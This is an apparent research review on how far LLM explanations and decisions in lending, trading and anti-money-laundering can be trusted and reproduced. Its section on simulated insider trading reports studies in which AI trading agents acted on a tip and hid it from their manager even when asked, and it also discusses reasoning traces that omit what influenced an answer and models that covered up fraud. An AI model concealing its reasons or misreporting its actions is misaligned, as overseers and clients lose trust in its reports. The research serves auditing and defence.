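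Even claude-sonnet-4-6 sometimes added assurances it could not verify. In a law school dataset, its letters to 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones stated that race or gender had played no part in the decision. The model was repeating this from the prompt and could not inspect the system it described. A lender needs separate evidence for any such statement in its letters. The statement also used part of the 250-word limit, and letters that included it mentioned fewer of the applicant's other circumstances.

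Automatic checking also makes errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues reviewed 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. *How good is my story?* (2024), an earlier study of the same technique, scrambled the attributions before passing them to the writing model, and the check flagged every resulting text. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that people had written from the same instructions. People may make the same errors, or the check may be too strict.

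*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also repairs the text. One component lists every mismatch in rank, sign or value, and another looks up the right figures and sends the writing model corrections. The check skips any value the text leaves out, so it has fewer values to check in a vague letter. A lender would also need the coverage check.

### The simulated inside trade

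Credit explanations can be wrong because a model misdescribes some numbers. In trading, researchers have tested whether a model conceals an improper reason for a trade. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known test. GPT-4 played an automated trader at an invented firm that was under pressure to perform. A colleague's message revealed a merger that was not yet public, and the model had been told that management disapproved of trading on such information. If it traded, it had to report the trade to its manager.

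According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on deception by language models, GPT-4 acted on an insider tip more often than not. When asked about inside information, it gave another justification more than 80% of the time. The researchers could tell that these accounts left out the tip because they had written it themselves. A compliance officer who read the same account might have no reason to suspect a tip existed.

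Later results vary a lot. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of Italy study, followed failed attempts to reproduce the trading half of the experiment. It found that models would disregard basic financial ethics and regulation, apparently with the exception of OpenAI's o1-preview, but it did not test how the models reported their actions. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused most of 149 insider-trading prompts.

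In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The public advice was to hold the stock, so a trader who bought it could not easily attribute the decision to public analysis. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and wrote the report. They varied the instructions and the kind of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it. Another language model judged the results.

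| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip (share of all runs) | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the tip in the report (share of those trades) | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Still concealed it when asked (share of those reports) | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three (share of all runs) | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams' total was higher almost entirely because they traded on the tip more often. Agents that made the trade concealed the tip in their reports about nine times in ten, whether they worked alone or in a team. Asking again hardly helped, which matters to compliance officers because follow-up questions are the natural response to a suspicious trade. Ethical instructions didn't reliably help either. Under "existential" pressure, the harshest kind tested, teams with such instructions still traded, concealed the tip and kept concealing it in 80% of runs.

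Honesty training reduced persistent concealment from 31% to 6% of single-agent runs and from 62% to 15% of team runs. Onyame and colleagues first trained the models on general examples of honesty, none involving trading. Each model then wrote its own answers while a smaller model, already trained for honesty, corrected them word by word. A compliance officer would see fewer false reports from models trained this way, but would still have no way to tell which reports were false.

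The seven models do not include the leading commercial ones. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) covers some of those in a different test, in which 16 models were instructed to protect a company's profits and checked for whether they covered up fraud and violent crime. Twelve complied in at least half of the runs, and the other four (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2) resisted. A firm cannot apply either study's rate to its own trading agent, because the results depend too much on the model and the instructions.

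Researchers also disagree about what these experiments measure. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to disclose it. A quarter of the time, the program trades on the tip and conceals it, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. He argues that a false report in the 2023 experiment similarly does not show that the model itself favoured concealment, because the prompt supplied the role, the objective and the pressure, and the software chose each word partly at random.

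He tested part of this himself by giving two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, the trading scenario and measuring how strongly each favoured denying the tip before it chose any words. The manager already knew about the tip in some versions but not in others. When she did not know, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, so the chance of misleading her affected the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma it was 59 points when the question was framed positively and 8 when framed negatively.

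Shkolnikov is right that a false report does not prove an intention to deceive. But the intention matters little to someone relying on the report. The client's account contains an illegal trade, and the report gives the wrong reason for it, whether the cause was a coin, a prompt or something the model learned in training. The cause matters more to the developer, who has to decide what to repair.

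### Reasoning written before the answer

In one run published by Onyame and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had acted on inside information and needed a reply that would not reveal this. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential. An auditor who could read the private reasoning would have caught the false report immediately. Chain of thought therefore looks like promising evidence, provided it contains the model's real reasons.

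*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models' stated reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in some versions they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. In both tests, the models tended to defend the wrong answer on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

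Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

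These were mostly general-knowledge and reasoning questions, so the percentages do not carry over to loans or trades, but the method does. A lender could add an irrelevant remark to half of its test files, such as a note that a colleague expects a refusal. If refusals rise and the reasoning never cites the remark, the reasoning omits something that influenced the decision. Trading research has focused mainly on whether the reported profits are credible. The practices that Xia and colleagues count across 80 trading systems include deducting transaction costs (47 studies) and keeping later data out of the tests (50 studies), neither of which shows whether a system's stated reasons for its trades are true.

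Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is even riskier. Shkolnikov told two models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". No choice existed at that point, because every run had identical text and therefore the same internal state. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8, the models answered 8 about 99.9% of the time.

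Similarly, if a model had already named a choice, its later explanation fitted that choice, even though no reason had been recorded beforehand. If Shkolnikov had placed a reason earlier in the conversation, the model could retrieve it. A loan officer who asks a chatbot the next day why it declined an application may therefore get a reason that the model composes on the spot from the file and the refusal. The officer has better evidence if the model wrote down its reasons before deciding and the lender kept them. But the hint experiments show that even those reasons may leave out the factor that tipped the decision.

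### Compliance narratives

A bank that suspects money laundering files a suspicious activity report, which includes a written account of what the customer did. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts this account from transactions, risk indicators and outside information so that a human investigator can revise it. A second model judges the draft for coherence and compliance with the reporting rules.

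A draft can be coherent and follow the rules while describing a payment that never took place. To catch this, someone has to compare each claim with the case file. The three credit checks adapt fairly well to this task. Every transaction in the draft should appear in the file with the same amount, date and direction. The draft should also mention the pattern that triggered the alert. If the alert concerned nine cash deposits just under the reporting limit, a draft that discusses only a foreign transfer omits the reason for the alert, even if the transfer is real.

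The reason for closing an alert is harder to test, because a true fact may have had nothing to do with the closure. Suppose a system closes the alert about the cash deposits and writes that they fit the customer's restaurant, which takes £40,000 a month in cash. The file confirms that figure, but a tester can change it to £4,000 and run the case again. If the system still closes the alert and gives the same reason, it was not comparing the deposits with the takings. Perhaps it closes nearly every alert about restaurants. Checking the explanation against the original file would not have revealed this, because every fact in the explanation was correct.

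A bank can learn little about either kind of text from the credit failure rates. Van den Bulck and colleagues could score letters automatically because each was based on a short table of SHAP values. A language model that reads a case file produces no such table. Investigators can use the file to confirm what the customer did, but not why the system closed the alert. They would need to build test cases with known answers, or rerun real cases with one fact changed, and count how often the stated reasons are true.

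### Passing a test and being true

One failed test can be enough to reject an explanation. Phi-2's text gave the applicant's income as a reason for the risk, but the attributions in its prompt showed income lowering the risk, so the text is not an accurate account of those attributions. Passing is much weaker evidence. Pratama and Tseng describe their three checks as necessary but not sufficient. A text about the same applicant that named only the loan amount, with the right direction, would pass all three while omitting the rented home and every other factor that mattered.

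An explanation can also match the attributions without matching the model. In the earlier example, one letter would give the loan as the reason and another the income, and each would pass a check against the method that produced it. A dishonest lender could also manipulate the attributions themselves. Pratama and Tseng cite earlier research in which an adversary fooled both SHAP and LIME. Both methods probe a model with unrealistic combinations of inputs, so a developer can build a model that detects these probes and produces unbiased results for them while discriminating against real applicants.

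Good average results are only limited evidence that a particular applicant's letter is correct. If a lender checks 100 randomly chosen letters and finds none wrong, it can rule out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence (0.97^100 is just under 5%). If it sends 10,000 letters, it could still give nearly 300 people a false reason. Checking every letter is better and costs little, but it shows only that each letter agrees with its attributions.

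To test the reason given for a particular refusal, the lender can rerun the model with only that input changed, as with the applicant whose debts fell from 60% to 58% of income. The result needs careful interpretation if the model is complicated. In Pratama and Tseng's system, changing the inputs by 1% moved the estimated chance of default by 7.8 percentage points on average, and once by nearly 33. If a small cut in the debts turns a refusal from such a model into an approval, the debts may have been the reason, or the model may be unstable around that applicant. The lender would also have to make equally small changes to inputs the letter doesn't mention, to see whether they reverse the refusal too.

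## Experiments on how people use explanations

Language models sometimes give false reasons for credit refusals and trades. These do less damage if the people reading them still reject the wrong outputs. A true explanation is of little use to a loan officer unless it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers can test how both kinds of explanation affect people's judgment by showing them a mix of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they accept.

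### Appropriate reliance and over-reliance

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A person relies appropriately on a system when they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 100 loan recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 80 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so 86 of the officer's decisions are correct. With explanations, the officer accepts 88 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 90 are correct. The explanations raise the officer's accuracy but also double the number of wrong recommendations the officer accepts. A bank might tolerate this for small loans but not for money-laundering alerts, where it may never discover that it wrongly closed an alert.

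For the same reason, counting how often people follow advice is not enough. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants received advice about a lemonade stand, with explanations that varied by group. The advice was right about 90% of the time, so anyone who followed every suggestion would have had a perfect adoption rate while also acting on all the wrong advice.

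### Explaining a credit refusal

In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 8,860 British adults. They used the FCA's credit file data to build a decision tree that predicts missed payments, and wrote five hypothetical credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant. They saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They knew the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers. Two of the five decisions were correct and three were wrong refusals.

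Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. The data explanation listed everything available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, along with the source and the average for past applicants. The features explanation listed only the inputs the algorithm considered and the importance and direction of each. A third group saw these two combined, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The results below give the share of correct judgements for the data explanation and, for the others, the difference from that share in percentage points.

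| Decision | Data | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one input alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Participants who saw the algorithm's exact rule did worst, although no explanation could be more faithful. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit, because its rule considered only debt collection accounts. Participants who knew the rule could confirm that the algorithm had followed it. Belton and colleagues suggest that this may have distracted them from asking whether the rule was sensible, although they did not design the experiment to test this.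 A faithful explanation therefore isn't enough to help people reject wrong outputs, and may even make them less critical.

Participants did not notice the problem. The group that saw the rule was the most likely to say it had enough information (78%, compared with 62% for the data explanation). All three groups that learned more about how the algorithm worked were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. A lender that chose its explanations by surveying customers could easily pick the least effective one.

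Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of them is better than none. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of errors. A lender whose mistakes came mostly from wrong data would do slightly better with the features explanation, even though it did worse overall. The last two refusals were wrong only according to the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment, so judging a high earner with debts in collection to be a bad risk was a less obvious mistake than overlooking a false entry.

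### Tailored investment advice

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 participants to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, chosen so that several rankings were defensible. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant preferred. For half of the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

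With standard arguments, 35.0% of participants (about 42 of 120) reconsidered their ranking, compared with 59.2% (about 71 of 120) with tailored ones. The odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled with tailored arguments (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). The tailored arguments contained no extra evidence, so better information about the stocks can't explain the difference. The researchers also matched the AI's manner of speaking to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on the rankings.

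Participants who heard tailored arguments recognised that the AI had personalised them and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Knowing about the tailoring evidently did not cancel its effect, and a firm that monitored its advice through customer ratings would have missed that effect. The participants who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway.

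Since no ranking was wrong, the experiment does not measure over-reliance. It does cast some doubt on the idea that reviewers can protect themselves by forming a view before they consult the AI. All the participants did this, and many still changed their minds. (There was no group that skipped the first ranking, so the step may still help.)

European law requires a kind of tailoring. According to *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, anyone who recommends a life insurance plan must explain the choice in terms of the client's characteristics, so that the client can make a "fully informed decision". Such an explanation should show why the plan suits the client. Rahman and colleagues' AI instead used personal details to make the same argument more appealing, and a client may struggle to tell these two kinds of tailoring apart.

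### What finance professionals ask for

Belton and colleagues studied members of the public, and note that there is little research on explanations in financial services. Loan officers and compliance staff know their field better than the public does, but they work under time pressure and can get used to a system that is nearly always right. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* reports what such professionals say they need. The researchers interviewed 20 people, from executives and developers to regulators, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed.

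The participants treated compliance, like accuracy, as a precondition. One consultant who certifies AI systems said a system with no explainability would not get approval. If a system met both conditions, whether staff would use it depended largely on how easy it was to understand. One participant had shown SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not follow the plots, so the participant had to sort each input's effect into categories such as linear, inverse or complex. Another participant used language models to make SHAP values easier to understand. A third said the text these models produce needs constant manual checking.

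The researchers recruited through their own network and social media, and most participants worked in Europe, so the rankings may not be typical. Interviews also can't show whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes. Confidence matched performance poorly in the FCA experiment, so a bank should not assume that staff who find an explanation easy to follow will make better decisions with it.

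### Human review

Banks usually have a person check a system's outputs for mistakes, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. This is still the norm for AI agents in Britain, where firms use them mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500.

Reviewers who see only the text can spot a contradiction, a missing reason or a reason that the bank's policy forbids. Phi-2's text had none of these faults. A reviewer who also had the application might wonder why the text didn't mention the large loan, but would need the attributions to discover that Phi-2 had got the effect of income backwards.

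The FCA experiment gives some support for showing reviewers the source data. In the refusal based on wrong data, the explanation listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. More than 90% of participants in every group challenged that refusal. Every group had the profile, so the experiment can't show how much it improved detection, but nobody could have found the discrepancy without it. Far more people missed the errors in the algorithm's logic, which did not create a mismatch between the explanation and the profile.

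Even careful reviewers struggle with rare errors. Suppose a lender issues 10,000 refusals, of which 300 are wrong because the model ignored a relevant input. If reviewers perform like the participants who saw the data explanation, they will challenge 51% of the wrong refusals, or 153, and miss the other 147. They will also challenge 6% of the 9,700 correct refusals, or 582. About four in five of their challenges will then be mistaken, which may well lead them to challenge less. Trained staff should do better, but false alarms can still outnumber real errors when errors are rare.

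Reviewers are also short of time. One participant in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* said financial crime investigators have targets to clear cases within one to three days. An officer who approves forty closures an hour has 90 seconds for each, enough to read a paragraph but hardly enough to compare it with months of transactions.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports on the views of officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In May 2026, the officials said they considered the usual remedy, human checks on individual outputs, an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they adopted the technology.

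The argument is persuasive because many failures cannot be seen in a single case. The person responsible for the process can check whether the approved model is running, compare error rates between groups of customers, and look for missing records, while a reviewer with one refusal letter can do none of this. But a declined applicant still needs someone who can reopen their case, and an executive accountable for the process still needs evidence of what the system did.

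Agents make case-by-case review even harder. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this industry forum expected the human in the loop to come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents. One member thought that tracking a language model's reasoning could help during development. This is a reasonable use, although the hint experiments showed how much such reasoning can omit.

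Despite the officials' criticism, regulators still propose human oversight. A June consultation report by the FSB (2026) proposes 12 sound practices for adopting AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include six forms of human oversight, ranging from a person approving every decision to looser arrangements in which people handle exceptions. Firms would choose among them based on factors such as how risky the use is and how autonomous and explainable the system is.

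### When explanations help

Explanations help in some conditions. The features explanation raised the detection of wrong data from 92% to about 94%, which cut missed errors by about a quarter. It probably helped because it was short and the false entry stood out, though Belton and colleagues warn that the advantage might disappear if the algorithm used many more inputs. The features explanation also helped people understand the algorithm. When asked which input mattered most, 85% of those who saw it answered correctly, compared with 67% of those who saw the data explanation, which did not contain that information.

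Conversation with an AI may help too, because a reviewer can ask about the point that seems doubtful. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they conversed with it than when they were given fixed explanations. But they also cite studies in which conversation made people over-rely on an AI that was wrong, and one in which adding explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

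Explanations are therefore most likely to help when they point to a specific fact that the reader can check against an independent source. In the restaurant alert, "the deposits fit monthly takings of £40,000" is useful if the investigator can check the figure against the customer's accounts, whereas "the activity is consistent with the customer's profile" gives the investigator nothing specific to check.

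A bank can test whether its explanations help reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue. It can give some reviewers the explanation and others only the file, then count how many of the known errors each group catches and how many correct outputs each group rejects. The test cases should include both false inputs and bad reasoning, because the FCA experiment found that the same explanation can help reviewers catch one kind of error and make them worse at catching the other.

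## Experiments on reproducing past decisions

When an applicant complains about a refusal six months later, an auditor may want to check that the lender's system produced it. The natural test is to run the system again on the same application. Rerunning the logistic regression that gave 30.4% takes a moment and gives 30.4% every time, provided the lender still has the weights. A language model may give a different answer even if nobody has changed the model or the application.

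### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

One reason is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a 60% chance and "refer" has 40%, the model will refer the same applicant in about two runs out of five. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most likely fragment, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same text.

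In practice, running a language model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output, because computers round. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each fragment of text it writes. When two fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes after that may differ.

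*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the order of addition varies mainly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. A provider's server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor divides up each sum. Many engineers had assumed the cause was that the processor does many sums in parallel and some finish before others, but a graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time. When the company's researchers multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, they got different results for that row. A lender's output can therefore depend on how busy the provider's server was, which an auditor cannot recreate.

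Changes to the system itself can have larger effects. The provider may replace the model, or a tool may return new data, such as a credit file that no longer shows a debt the applicant has since repaid. An auditor can let the agent call its tools again or feed it the responses stored from the original run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that the two methods measure different things, since calling the tools again mixes changes in the agent with changes in the data. Stored responses avoid this problem, but if the agent requests something it didn't request originally, the auditor has no stored response to give it.

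### Deterministic inference and its cost

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Normally, when few requests arrive, the software splits a long sum among several processor cores so that none sit idle, then combines the partial sums. This is fast but changes the order of addition. Batch-invariant software keeps the order fixed, which makes it somewhat slower.

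*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites the experiment that drew attention to the problem, in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different completions to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Morph, 2026) reports that all the completions matched with batch-invariant software, at an overhead of about 34%. If the overhead is extra running time, a set of alerts that now takes ten hours to process would take over 13. Morph sells a code-editing model, and the overhead will vary with the model and hardware, so a bank should measure it on its own system.

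A bank that runs its own model can already use this method. Thinking Machines released code that runs Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, deterministically on vLLM, a common open-source program for serving models (Willison, 2025). A bank that uses a hosted model depends on the provider to offer deterministic runs. Thinking Machines warn that even with this method, a different processor or software version may give a different result. To replay a loan decision exactly after five years, a bank may have to keep the old hardware and software as well as the old weights.

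### How often five models repeated their text

Khatchadourian and Franco measured how often language models produce identical text in three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, wrote client summaries with a fixed disclaimer, and turned questions into database queries. Each model ran each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2. The researchers also fixed the order in which the software retrieved passages from the reports, since a different order would have changed the prompt. At a temperature of zero, these shares of the outputs were identical:

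| Model | Parameters | Report questions | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | Over 40 billion | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect score starts at 80.6%, so a model that scored 100% might still produce different text in almost one run in five. GPT-OSS's score of 12.5% represents two runs out of 16, with an interval from 3.5% to 36%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but the order in the middle is uncertain.

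The researchers also sent 1, 4 or 16 requests at the same time. The published tables break down results by number of simultaneous requests only for Qwen, which repeated its text perfectly at all three levels when the temperature was zero. At a temperature of 0.2, its score on the report questions was 56% with 1 request, 94% with 4 and 56% with 16, which suggests noise more than an effect of load. Sixteen simultaneous requests to a local machine are a mild test compared with a busy provider's traffic.

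Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are inherently less consistent and that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Five models are too few to support these conclusions. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four ran on IBM's cloud service, so size was not the only difference. (Both researchers work for IBM, which also makes Granite.) GPT-OSS scored equally badly on all three tasks at a temperature of zero, and its score on database queries rose to 31% at the higher temperature. This suggests a problem with how the service ran the model. The model in the Thinking Machines test was almost twice as large as GPT-OSS and gave identical outputs every time once the engineers made the order of addition constant, so size alone does not prevent exact repetition.

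### The same decision by different routes

Agents can repeat a decision without repeating the steps that led to it. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs on two sets of 50 invented cases. In one set, an agent triaged money-laundering alerts and other suspicious transactions. In the other, it repaired, escalated or quarantined faulty data records. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the faulty-record cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

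One of these records contained a negative trade price. All three runs put it in quarantine, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have found no difference between the runs. The runs may not even have agreed on the decision, because the software entered "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the agent's text, and the logs don't show when this happened. Conversely, on three alerts, a smaller version of GPT-OSS always used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

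The number of runs also affects these percentages. If an agent gives the same answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time and eight runs only about 43%. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so the test was easier for the hosted models.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), published in July, tested two newer models on triaging the alerts and faulty records. This time the software saved the agent's tool requests and the responses, and it did not fill in missing decisions. Each model ran every case three times. The scores below give the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the case.

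| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, requests and responses | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, because at least one run always matches itself. The scores in the bottom row are therefore closer to no agreement than they appear. Some differences were trivial, such as the wording of a note to a colleague, but others changed the information the agent retrieved. In one data case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order each time and always escalated, but in one run it worded a search differently and found no precedents. The other two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. If the agent had cited those precedents to explain its decision, the explanation could have been true only of the two runs that found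 them.

### Provider updates and agent arrangements

Han ran four studies of whether a firm can recover a past decision after something in the system has changed. The first two used 32 invented cases, eight each from credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing.

In the first study, Han gave the cases to four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days, with identical instructions and three runs per case. The second release reproduced the original action in every case, scoring 1.000. The score then fell to 0.906, or 29 of 32. Every changed verdict was more cautious than the original, such as holding a stock instead of buying it. The third and fourth releases changed different cases, so a bank could not have told from a stable overall score which old decisions it could no longer reproduce. An auditor needs to know what the bank's system did at the time, even though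 the newer verdicts may well be better.

Providers can also remove the settings that a replay needs. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero, and Anthropic has never let customers fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Han tested the effect of these settings on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model run locally. At a temperature of zero, a single agent gave the same verdict in all five runs of every case. With neither setting fixed, an average of 83% of runs gave the most common verdict with one agent, and 74% did with ten.

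Fixing the settings did not guarantee an exact replay on a hosted model. A dated release of Claude Haiku, run at temperature zero, departed from its usual verdict once in 320 runs. Opus 5, whose temperature Han could not set, did so once in 960. In that run, Opus referred an applicant it otherwise approved, citing a single missed payment. A loan officer who saw only this run would have found the reason sensible. Han notes that one deviation is too few to estimate a rate.

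In the second study, Han kept the small Llama model and changed how many agents shared the work. In one version, a single agent saw the case and decided. In the ten-agent version, some agents extracted the facts and policy limits, others assessed those reports, and a final agent chose the action without seeing the case. At a temperature of zero, each version always repeated its verdicts, but the two versions agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Each case allowed two or three actions, so two systems choosing at random would have agreed on between a third and a half of the cases. A firm that records the model but not the arrangement of agents therefore cannot expect to recover its decisions.

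### A refreshed credit model

Han's third study shows that replay can fail without any language model or randomness. Han trained a logistic regression with five inputs on 5,808 home-equity credit records from FICO, and then trained it again on 7,745 records. Both versions used the same code and thresholds, denying applicants with a score of at least 0.55, approving those below 0.45 and referring the rest to a person.

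The refresh changed the action for 23 of the 1,937 applicants (1.2%) whose records Han had kept out of the training data. Both versions did equally well by the usual standard. Given one randomly chosen good borrower and one bad one, each ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. One applicant's score fell by 0.0092, from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which turned a denial into a referral. All 23 applicants had started within 0.0161 of a threshold, and their scores had moved no further than a typical applicant's. Moving the thresholds did not solve the problem. Han tried 39 pairs, and with every pair the refresh still changed at least 14 actions.

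Each version gave the same answer in all ten runs. The old version reproduced the denial exactly, but the current one could not. A bank that tested only whether its current model gives consistent answers would have missed this failure. A model of this kind consists of a handful of numbers, so a lender has little excuse for not keeping every version it has used.

### Stable verdicts that ignore the applicant

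For the fourth study, Han took 32 of the real FICO applications, of which the original credit model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. None of them were among the 23 borderline cases. Two small Llama models then judged the applications, working alone or in chains of up to 50 agents. These are some of the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Arrangement | Runs that gave the usual verdict | Usual verdicts on the 32 applications |
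|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, temperature zero | 100% | Approve 32 |
| 1 agent, temperature not set | 86% | Approve 32 |
| 2 agents, temperature not set | 66% | Refer 22, deny 7, approve 3 |
| 10 agents, temperature not set | 62% | Deny 19, refer 13 |
| 50 agents, temperature not set | 74% | Deny 30, refer 2 |

The version in the top row repeated every verdict and every word of its record. It also approved everyone, including the 12 applicants whom the credit model had denied. A bank that monitored only consistency would have given its best rating to a system whose verdicts did not depend on the application. The invented cases show the same problem in compliance work. As the chain grew to 40 agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, and its overall consistency recovered from 75% to 88%.

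Han suggests that long chains cause this collapse into a single answer. The results only partly support this, because a single agent working alone approved everyone, and adding a second agent spread the verdicts over all three actions. The larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, approved 31 of 32 applicants when it worked alone and referred 30 of 32 in a chain of 50. Both models are very small by current standards and may be unable to judge a credit application. Han's warning about the measure still holds, because a consistency score would not have revealed this inability either.

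### Larger models and consistency

Khatchadourian and Franco found that larger models were less consistent, whereas Han concludes that more capable models are better at reproducing their verdicts. The experiments differed in almost every respect, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

| | Khatchadourian and Franco | Han |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 7 to 120 billion parameters | Llama with 3 and 8 billion; Claude Sonnet 5, size undisclosed |
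| Serving | One local, four on IBM's cloud | Llama local, Claude hosted by Anthropic |
| Temperature | Zero or 0.2 | Not set |
| What had to match | Every character of the output | One verdict out of two or three |

The last row matters most because a model can word its answer differently every time and still always recommend a referral. When Han left the temperature unset and required every word of the record to match, all three models scored zero on all 32 cases, so the more capable model had no advantage. Khatchadourian's July results fit the same pattern. Two large hosted models repeated about 95% of their decisions but only about half of the steps behind them.

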